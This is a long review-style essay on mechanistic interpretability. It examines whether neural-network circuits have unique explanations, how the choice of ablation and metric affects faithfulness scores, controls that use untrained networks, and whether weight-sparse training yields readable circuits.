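Olah and colleagues can be wrong about the car neuron only if there is a correct description of its circuit, and many researchers who test circuits doubt that there always is one. They accept that the model itself is definite and gives the same logits for the same input. But they regard a circuit as a summary of the model, and an analyst must choose a dataset, a metric, a granularity and a kind of ablation to write one. Changing any of these may change the best summary, even though the model stays the same.

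Some researchers claim only that a circuit has no definite meaning until whoever found it states the task, the unit and the test. Others make the stronger claim that many different subgraphs pass the same test even when all three are fixed.

### How many subgraphs there are

The number of possible circuits makes the stronger claim plausible. A circuit either includes or excludes each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which gives 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2.2 × 10⁴³, possible sets. Even if the circuit must have exactly 26 heads, like the indirect-object circuit, there are about 2.9 × 10²⁸ sets. If circuits are defined by the model's 32,491 edges instead, the number of possible subgraphs has 9,781 digits.

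Almost all of these 26-head sets would fail any sensible test, but if only one in 10²⁰ passed, about 290 million would still pass. An analyst who stops at the first set that passes does not know whether it is the only one.

Several different circuits may pass the same test, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and different combinations can reach the same total. Suppose five heads raise the right answer's lead by 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the test requires a lead of 1.5. The heads that add 1.0 and 0.5 pass together, and so do the heads that add 0.8 and 0.7, although the two pairs share no heads. This is a better reason to expect real alternatives than the number of possible subgraphs. That number doesn't establish that any alternatives exist, and many of them might be the same circuit with a few idle heads swapped.

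In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a proof. They assume that the edges' contributions to an answer roughly add up, and that the model prefers its answer by enough that small differences in the total don't change it. As the number of edges grows, some combinations of edges with little overlap must then produce nearly the same total, and so the same answer. The first assumption is the weak point, because real components also affect one another. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether an actual network contains such alternatives.

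### Networks small enough to search completely

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to test every circuit. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. They ran every subgraph as a network of its own, with all other neurons and connections removed, and called a circuit perfect if it made no errors.

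The network contained 85 perfect circuits. The researchers looked for readings of each one, meaning ways to assign a logic gate such as AND or OR to every neuron so that the gate's values fit the neuron's activations. They counted readings that differed only by swapping the labels 0 and 1 as one. The circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a procedure first and then looking for it in the network. They tested two of 56 equivalent formulas for XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". If the network implements a procedure, intervening on the neurons that supposedly hold an intermediate result should change the output exactly as the procedure predicts. Both procedures passed this test perfectly, at a combined 159 different placements in the same six hidden neurons.

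Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These figures are underestimates because the researchers left out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. But training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Both results are relevant to language models, which are far larger than these networks but also have far more to learn.

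The 85 circuits are probably not 85 separate mechanisms. The whole network counts as a perfect circuit, and so does any perfect circuit with an idle connection added, so some of the 85 presumably contain others. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they include two different procedures that both pass a demanding causal test.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. An explanation that lets someone predict or control a network may be good enough, even if another would work equally well. The lack of a unique explanation matters more to someone who wants to understand what the network does, and Méloux and colleagues find the current criteria too weak for this purpose. Preferring the smallest circuit would not fix this, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and it seems arbitrary to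 reject a quite different explanation for having one extra node. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network it leaves out, or testing it in several independent ways.

Méloux and colleagues also consider that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different basic quantities but predict the same results. Some may object that toy networks reveal little about language models, but Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should explain why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, which is modest evidence that the problem persists.

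### Alternative circuits in language models

Chen and colleagues used DiscoGP to look for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. DiscoGP learns by gradient descent which edges to keep and sets the rest to zero. After finding one circuit for the indirect-object task, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both picked the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits.

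The researchers then ran 20 searches with the penalty. The resulting circuits were more than 99% accurate on average, but only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. The penalty was not the main cause, because searches without it that differed only in their random starting points shared just 20 edges out of 6,560. Pairs of circuits for eight other standard tasks overlapped by 5 to 11%.

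These results are strong evidence that a search for an accurate, sparse circuit has many solutions, but weaker evidence for Chen and colleagues' interpretation that the intact model runs many separate mechanisms side by side. When the researchers removed only the first circuit's edges, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing between two names. The remaining edges included 93% of the second circuit, so most of it should have kept working if it were a separate mechanism. Either the few edges the two circuits share have an effect far out of proportion to their number, or the second circuit works only when nearly everything else is inactive, which is never the case in the intact model.

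Chen and colleagues' own results give some support to the idea of an important shared part. Three edges, which run from the input through the first MLP block and one head in the eleventh layer to the output, reach 86.7% accuracy by themselves. Removing any one of them from the full model made almost no difference, but removing two cut accuracy to about 31%. Searches that excluded all three found no good circuit for the whole task, but they succeeded when the researchers split the task by the order of the names and searched each order separately.

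Which circuits qualify also depends on how strict the test is. A circuit passes the accuracy test if it ranks one name above another, whatever probabilities it gives the rest of the vocabulary. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared this test with a stricter one that required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every token. The lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6% under the accuracy test to 34% under the stricter one, so the stricter test excludes many of the alternatives, though far from all of them.

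Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied exhaustive search to language models with between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The work built on a demonstration by Goodfire in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", an intermediate step towards the answer. Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions and selected 12 neurons for each. Overwriting these neurons with their activations from the simpler first-step question made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

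A set of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small preference, or margin, for the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where the margin was larger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is only suggestive. It unexpectedly fits Chen and colleagues' proof, in which a large margin protects an answer when a circuit reproduces it imperfectly. A large margin also means that fewer small groups of neurons can overturn the answer.

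### How the ablation changes the score

The claim that a circuit has no definite meaning apart from the test rests on different evidence. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices behind every faithfulness score:

- the size of the units
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to put in place of the original activation
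- whether to intervene at every token position or only at some
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

They then rescored the indirect-object circuit, which had originally kept 87% of the model's lead. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. When they also kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100% of the model's lead. This is arguably the fairest test of the circuit, because Wang and colleagues described it in terms of edges and positions. The score fell when they replaced activations with values from another prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated at every position. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the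 circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model has leads of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has leads of 3 and 2. Averaging the leads first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first. Miller and colleagues got a substantially higher score by calculating the percentages first. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because prompts where its lead is larger than the model's offset prompts where its lead is smaller.

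Miller and colleagues tested whether the choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct, as well as the score, by using models whose correct circuit is known. Tracr compiles a short program directly into the weights of a tiny transformer, with no training. One such model calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. Its attention head uses the edge from the input only for the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. If the activation is instead replaced with zero, the model loses the position information and fails, so the edge does belong.

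Conmy and colleagues had tested three automatic search methods using the zero-ablation version of the circuit as the correct answer. The methods replaced activations with values from other prompts instead of zeros, and all three appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search as for the correct answer, and made all three methods work with edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

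This example shows that the right circuit can depend on the question being asked. It is often cited against the idea of a true circuit, which is a broader conclusion than it supports. Zero ablation tests what the model needs to do the task at all, while replacing activations with those from another prompt tests what it needs to tell one prompt from another. In the compiled model, each of these questions has one right answer, and the search methods found it. Similarly, for the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to analysts who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to those who take this decision as given. Researchers can handle this dependence by stating which question they are asking. The effects of averaging order and reference-set size are more troubling, because nobody chooses these to ask a different question.

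Yavuz shows how the wrong ablation can mislead. Twelve neurons in a small model seemed important for answering questions about capital cities, since setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the twelve neurons the values they take on other capital-city questions also had almost no effect, because their activations were nearly the same whatever the country. The model relied on this constant signal, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the neurons carried information about any particular capital. The usual comparison with random neurons did not reveal this.

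### Formal tests of six circuits

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what an ideal circuit, or a random one, would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) therefore turns the usual expectations of a circuit into statistical tests, three of which describe an ideal circuit.

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. The researchers allowed the circuit to come out ahead between 40 and 60% of the time.
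- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, how well the rest of the model does on an example should have no statistical relation to how well the intact model does.
- Minimality: every edge should matter more than an irrelevant one. To obtain irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from them.

The tests covered two compiled circuits and four that other researchers had found in trained transformers. Two of the tasks have not yet been described. In the docstring task, a model predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. In the greater-than task, it completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" so that the second year is later than the first.

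| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Share of x tokens | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

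The compiled circuits passed all three tests, so the tests are possible to pass. No circuit from a trained model passed all three, and the two from GPT-2 small passed none. Removing about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, or about half of those in the greater-than circuit, caused little loss of faithfulness.

Both passes and failures can be misleading. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit does worse, not by how much, so a circuit that was always worse by a tiny amount would fail. A circuit can also pass the equivalence and independence tests because they are too weak to detect a violation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this occurs.

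Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random subgraphs, and the circuits did much better on this test. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than those containing 30%. Ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating the same number of random edges outside it. They conclude that published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

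One result from these comparisons supports Miller and colleagues. For the two GPT-2 circuits, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, which should not happen if damage measures importance. This occurred when the replacement activations came from an altered prompt, but not when they were zeros.

### Noise, mixed data and real alternatives

Several later papers have tried to separate the reasons circuits vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error, where the result varies with the sample or the random seed, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. More data and better methods can reduce estimation error, but they don't help when several pathways in the network are each sufficient for the behaviour. The paper considers this the main problem for causal methods and recommends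 more targeted interventions for such cases.

Some of the variation in published circuits comes from estimation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that when researchers resample the data, a revised attribution method gives circuits that are at least as stable as those from a standard method, and usually more so, with comparable faithfulness. But better estimates cannot remove all the variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured the importance of edges in GPT-2 small by exact intervention, with no approximation, and the scores still varied from one input to the next. The paper also notes that its measures of stability treat all edges alike, so they could miss a stable core surrounded by unimportant edges that vary. Such a core would favour the anatomist's view that a circuit is a fixed part of the model.

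Circuits can also vary because a dataset contains more than one task. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the standard procedure averages importance scores over all examples and returns one circuit, without checking that the model processes the examples in the same way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits. A single circuit for the whole dataset is then a mixture of these circuits, and researchers who find different mixtures are not necessarily describing competing mechanisms.

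A model may also use several pathways for the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work on Llama-2 7B, in which several pathways wrote the answer in parallel while the model reasoned step by step. A circuit containing only one of these pathways would be incomplete, even though the model does use that pathway.

### The control with untrained networks

A search can also help create the circuit it finds. Methods such as DiscoGP adjust a mask, a list of which weights or edges to keep, to improve performance on the task. In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues showed that searching for a mask can produce working subnetworks even in a network with random, untrained weights. Good performance by a circuit found this way is therefore not enough to show that the circuit formed during training.

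One control is to run the same search on an untrained network. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) did this for two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*. On most tasks, circuits from the untrained networks did worse than circuits from the trained ones, often by about 10 percentage points and at most by about 25. They argue that the search can't simply be making circuits out of noise, because the untrained networks would then have done equally well.

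The argument is sound, but the random networks did surprisingly well. In a task with 15 vowels, where guessing would be right about 7% of the time, their circuits identified 77% of vowels with HuBERT's architecture and 74% with Wav2Vec 2.0's. The trained networks' circuits identified 89% and 86%. The complete trained Wav2Vec 2.0, with a simple classifier on top, identified only 55%, fewer than the circuit that the mask search found in random weights. In one task, detecting fake speech with Wav2Vec 2.0, the trained network's circuit did no better than the random network's.

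A circuit that far outperforms the model it comes from is also a questionable explanation of that model. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the mask adapts the network to the task, much as further training would. This is most concerning when the search can switch individual weights on and off, as it could here. Chen and colleagues' search could choose only among edges, so it had less room to build something new, though it still optimised performance directly. Wang and colleagues did not optimise a mask to find the indirect-object heads, so the control matters less for their circuit.

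Untrained networks can also produce readable features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description identified text that activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes.

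However, the features from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, in late layers as much as in early ones. Features from the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract properties. A random network still produces related activations whenever it reads the same token, so an autoencoder can find simple patterns in it. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may well capture what a trained model has learned, but that a good description score doesn't prove it.

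*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain responses to photographs of people. The paper recommends routine comparison with random networks but describes passing it as a minimal requirement. A researcher could also randomise a single block, or use a partly trained checkpoint, to find out which part of training a result depends on.

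### Whether there is one explanation to find

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued more generally that large neural networks are complex systems, which resist compression into an account short enough for a person to grasp. On this view, a circuit small enough to understand leaves out many of the small contributions that the behaviour depends on.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the search for mechanisms. They argue that a model that generalises has learned regularities in its training data, and that its internal structure therefore contains an explanation of its behaviour. They call an analyst's account of the model explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate results it predicts at each layer match the model's activations. This standard is stricter than ordinary faithfulness, which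 compares only the final output. A circuit that reached the right output through different intermediate steps would meet the ordinary standard but not theirs.

This answers part of the case against circuits. If there is a fact about which intermediate results the model computes, some circuits with the right output are better than others. To apply this standard to Chen and colleagues' two circuits, for example, one could compare the activations inside each with those of the intact model. Since the circuits set more than 95% of edges to zero, one or both might compute quite different intermediate results.

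But more than one explanation can meet a well-defined standard. Each of Méloux and colleagues' 45,543 readings already fits the activations of the neurons it describes. Checking activations against those of the intact network might exclude some of the 85 circuits, but it would not decide between an AND and an OR that fit the same neuron equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the model's own explanation is unique, but the cross-reference to their argument for this is broken in the conference version of the paper. They also accept that the best account depends on the analyst's concepts and purposes, including how much precision the analyst needs. They therefore concede much of what the task-relative view claims about circuits, but maintain that the model limits which accounts are acceptable.

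Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition doesn't resolve Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection either. A complete record of every multiplication in the model would be perfectly faithful by that definition, but no one could read it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that they need a further assumption, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms a generalising network learns. They present it as a conjecture and say that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

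Existing tests of this conjecture cover only narrow tasks. The induction circuit is short, readable and close to the ideal, so at least some learned behaviour in small transformers can be compressed. The indirect-object circuit is about as readable, but it fails all three of Shi and colleagues' ideal tests in a model that is tiny by current standards. Neither result settles the matter for a large model as a whole. Its individual behaviours could each be simple to explain even if the whole model is too complex for anyone to understand or describe briefly.

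## The view that readable circuits have to be trained in

The Principle of Explanatory Optimism concerns networks produced by ordinary training, but some researchers would rather change the training. They think ordinary training spreads each behaviour over many units that also serve other behaviours, because the loss rewards only accurate prediction, not simple mechanisms. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that even a perfect analysis might recover an algorithm too complicated to understand. In one of their examples, a small transformer learned to add two-digit numbers, but its attention spread information about every token across all positions. When they penalised attention connections during training, the model still added correctly but used only a few connections.

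Proposals of this kind differ in how much engineers specify. They can write out the whole circuit, decide which part of the network handles which material, or only limit the number of connections.

### Compiled programs and designed modules

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), the compiler behind the models with known circuits in the previous section, sets a transformer's weights without any training. It starts from a program in RASP, a small language whose operations match what transformers can do. Tracr represents the program as a graph, works out which values each variable can take, and translates each operation into a ready-made block. An operation applied to each position separately becomes an MLP block, and one that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head. Tracr then assigns the blocks to layers, gives every variable its own dimensions in the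 residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices.

In the model that calculates the share of x tokens, an MLP block marks each x, and an attention head averages the marks up to each position. On the input "xacx", the MLP block produces 1, 0, 0, 1 and the attention head produces 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Twelve of the residual stream's 14 dimensions hold the input, and the other two hold the marks and the averages.

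The variables don't overlap because Tracr reserves separate space for each. When Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions, the model dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition. Gradient descent can therefore introduce overlap into a network that starts without any, at least when dimensions are limited.

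Compiling a model requires a program, and nobody knows how to write one that predicts ordinary text. Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model. Compiled models therefore serve mainly as test cases for interpretability methods. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes *InterpBench*, which makes these test cases more realistic by training a new transformer to keep a compiled program's circuit while its weights come to resemble those of conventionally trained models.

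Ordinary training sometimes produces a short program without any such help. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrote trained transformers as RASP programs and used interventions to find a small part that was sufficient. They often recovered simple programs from small transformers that had learned algorithmic tasks and could handle inputs longer than those in training. But these tasks have short solutions, and predicting ordinary text may not have one.

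Engineers can also design the modules and let training determine what each one does. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), engineers usually optimise the routing to spread work evenly across experts, regardless of content. An expert therefore may not specialise in a subject such as code or French. Some newer variants aim at interpretability, for example by forcing many hidden units inside each expert to zero.

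*Gradient Routing* (2024) gives engineers more control over which parts of a model learn from which text. During training, gradients determine how each weight changes in response to a text. Gradient routing multiplies them by a mask, usually of ones and zeros, that depends on the text, so that text on a given subject updates only a chosen region of the model. The mask doesn't change the activations, so the region still helps to process all other text.

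Steerling, the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), instead has a built-in layer of more than 100,000 concepts that people can understand. In each of these designs, engineers decide where some kind of information belongs, but an analyst would still have to discover how the model computes it.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited how many connections a model could have and let training determine which ones to keep, without specifying a program or modules. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which announced the work, describes the idea as a bet that a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, will be easier to understand.

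After every training step, the researchers kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The optimiser still calculated updates for the zeroed weights, so a weight could return if its update was large enough. Training began with every weight in use, and the researchers gradually reduced the fraction they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network.

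With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, which are the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many channels would use up connections needed elsewhere. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has fewer of them per neuron. Gao and colleagues found that widening a model in this way improved both prediction and interpretability.

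The models resembled GPT-2 in design and learned from Python code that other language models had generated. To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. Each node was a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single read from or write to the residual stream, and each edge was one nonzero weight. Every node had a trainable mask that either kept it or froze its value at the average over the pretraining data. Gradient descent adjusted the masks to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer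 a probability of about 86%.

At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense model, where nearly all weights are nonzero. The difference was similar at every loss the researchers required of the circuits. Performance dropped severely when they ablated only a circuit's few nodes and left the rest of the model intact, so the circuits were necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

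### Closing quotes and counting brackets

A small circuit can still be unreadable, so Gao and colleagues interpreted three by hand. They picked circuits that looked simple, spent about a day on each, and removed leftover nodes that hardly affected the result. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
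2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the last position is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
3. The head copies the value to the last position. A positive value raises the logit of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which are in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that an analyst could trace a circuit like this from the weights alone, without choosing a task first. Some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning across all the pretraining data.

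The circuit for nested lists determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to the residual stream as a measure of depth. If the average exceeds a threshold, a second head raises the logit of the double bracket.

Averaging is a poor way to count because the result also depends on the length of the text. Suppose every open bracket contributes 1, every other token contributes 0, and the threshold is 0.15.

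| Input | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a stray bracket in a comment | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tested for both kinds of failure and found both. The complete model failed on long lists, as did the pruned circuit. This is better evidence than a low loss on the original task, because the researchers derived the prediction from the circuit and then confirmed it on a different kind of input. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may rely on a similar average, but they could also fail for other reasons.

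This circuit is harder to separate from its surroundings. The simplified version has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without data from the task.

Their third circuit tracks a variable's type in two steps that resemble an induction circuit. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that place and copies the type from there. The researchers consider this account only partial.

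### Still learned, and still found by pruning

Engineers limited the connections in these models, but training produced the quote detector and the bracket averaging. Analysts found both by choosing a task and learning a mask, so sparse training doesn't remove the risk that the mask search creates part of the circuit analysts report.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) looked for this problem in two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks, and their advantage was weaker and less consistent on a third. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsensical task, in which a sentence about a girl had to continue with "when" and a sentence about a boy with "is". This circuit was still tiny, with about 30 nodes enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the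 ordinary task of choosing "she" or "he".

Some nodes also changed their role. One attention head in the complete model attended to the earlier name to choose the pronoun, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every position. It still got the right answer only because the remaining value channels responded almost exclusively to names.

Drori's clearest example uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. If the two people always have opposite genders, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori pruned one model 100 times on such sentences, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used this wrong rule and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying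 on that rule.

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The experiments also replaced pruned activations with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and Drori suspects that averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. The bracket circuit has independent support from its failure on long lists, but the 16-fold difference in size has less support because it depends on the pruning method throughout. Drori proposes repeating that comparison with a method that selects for faithfulness. One reply to the post suggests letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit can't succeed just because errors from the missing parts cancel out.

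Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that the analyst's choices still matter in larger sparse models. Their models had about 416 million weights, with between 25 and 90% set to zero, and learned to predict the next step in short synthetic logical proofs. A dense model and one with 75% zeros appeared to share most of their ten highest-scoring attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

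### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid choosing a task by studying individual weights across all kinds of text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set a single weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

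To test a function, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the function applied, and then did the reverse. They measured the share of the damage that each version avoided:

recovery = 1 − (extra loss with the weight restored only where the function applies) / (extra loss with the weight removed everywhere)

inverse = 1 − (extra loss with the weight restored only elsewhere) / (extra loss with the weight removed everywhere)

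Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, restoring it only where the function applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, and restoring it only elsewhere reduces it to 0.0009. Recovery is then 0.9 and inverse is 0.1. A description passed if recovery was at least 0.75, inverse was at most 0.25, and the function applied to at most half of all positions. Without this last condition, a function that was nearly always true could pass without explaining anything.

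The researchers sampled nonzero weights from MLP blocks in four models: the sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Python model, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Story model, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
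| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The dense models show why the controls matter. About one in eight of their weights seemed interpretable at first, but almost none of those descriptions held up on ten new samples of text. (The abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match the reliable rates in the results.)

Even in the better sparse model, about 85% of the nonzero weights lack a reliable description. Some of these weights may have a role that the test can't express, since the functions look only at nearby tokens and most only check for particular ones. A description that passes the test is also limited, because it covers when a weight matters but not what it computes. In one number-detecting neuron, for example, separate weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

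The results for dense models are compatible with Cammarata's claim that ordinary neurons are readable. A neuron in a dense model combines many weights, each with a tiny effect, so it could have one clear meaning even if no single weight did.

### The cost, and ways around it

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Current chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, which makes it hard to save work by skipping zeros. On an H100 chip, the units that multiply these blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, against about 60 trillion for all the others, but scattered nonzero weights can't make good use of the faster units. The researchers conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match dense ones in efficiency, and that training a leading model this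 way is infeasible. In an online comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a new model a downside, which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. Sheng and Fu's models had at least about 42 million nonzero weights, but their narrow proof tasks provide little evidence about whether a capable general model would remain readable at that size.

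Limiting how many neurons are active, instead of how many connections there are, may take fewer resources. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block could be active at a time. A language model used descriptions of sampled neurons to tell text that activated them from text that didn't, and was right 86.6% of the time. It was right 60.5% of the time for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons (median 12) reproduced at least 95% of the probability of the model's answer. Each of these circuits explains only one prediction, which is easier than explaining a whole task. Within the range tested, reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 required an MLP block only about 2.3 times as wide to keep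 the loss the same.

Another approach is to use a sparse model to study a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained the two side by side, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before every attention and MLP block. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second example, on Python line endings, had a weaker effect. Both results show that changes found in the sparse model can control the dense model's behavior, but the dense model may not use the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

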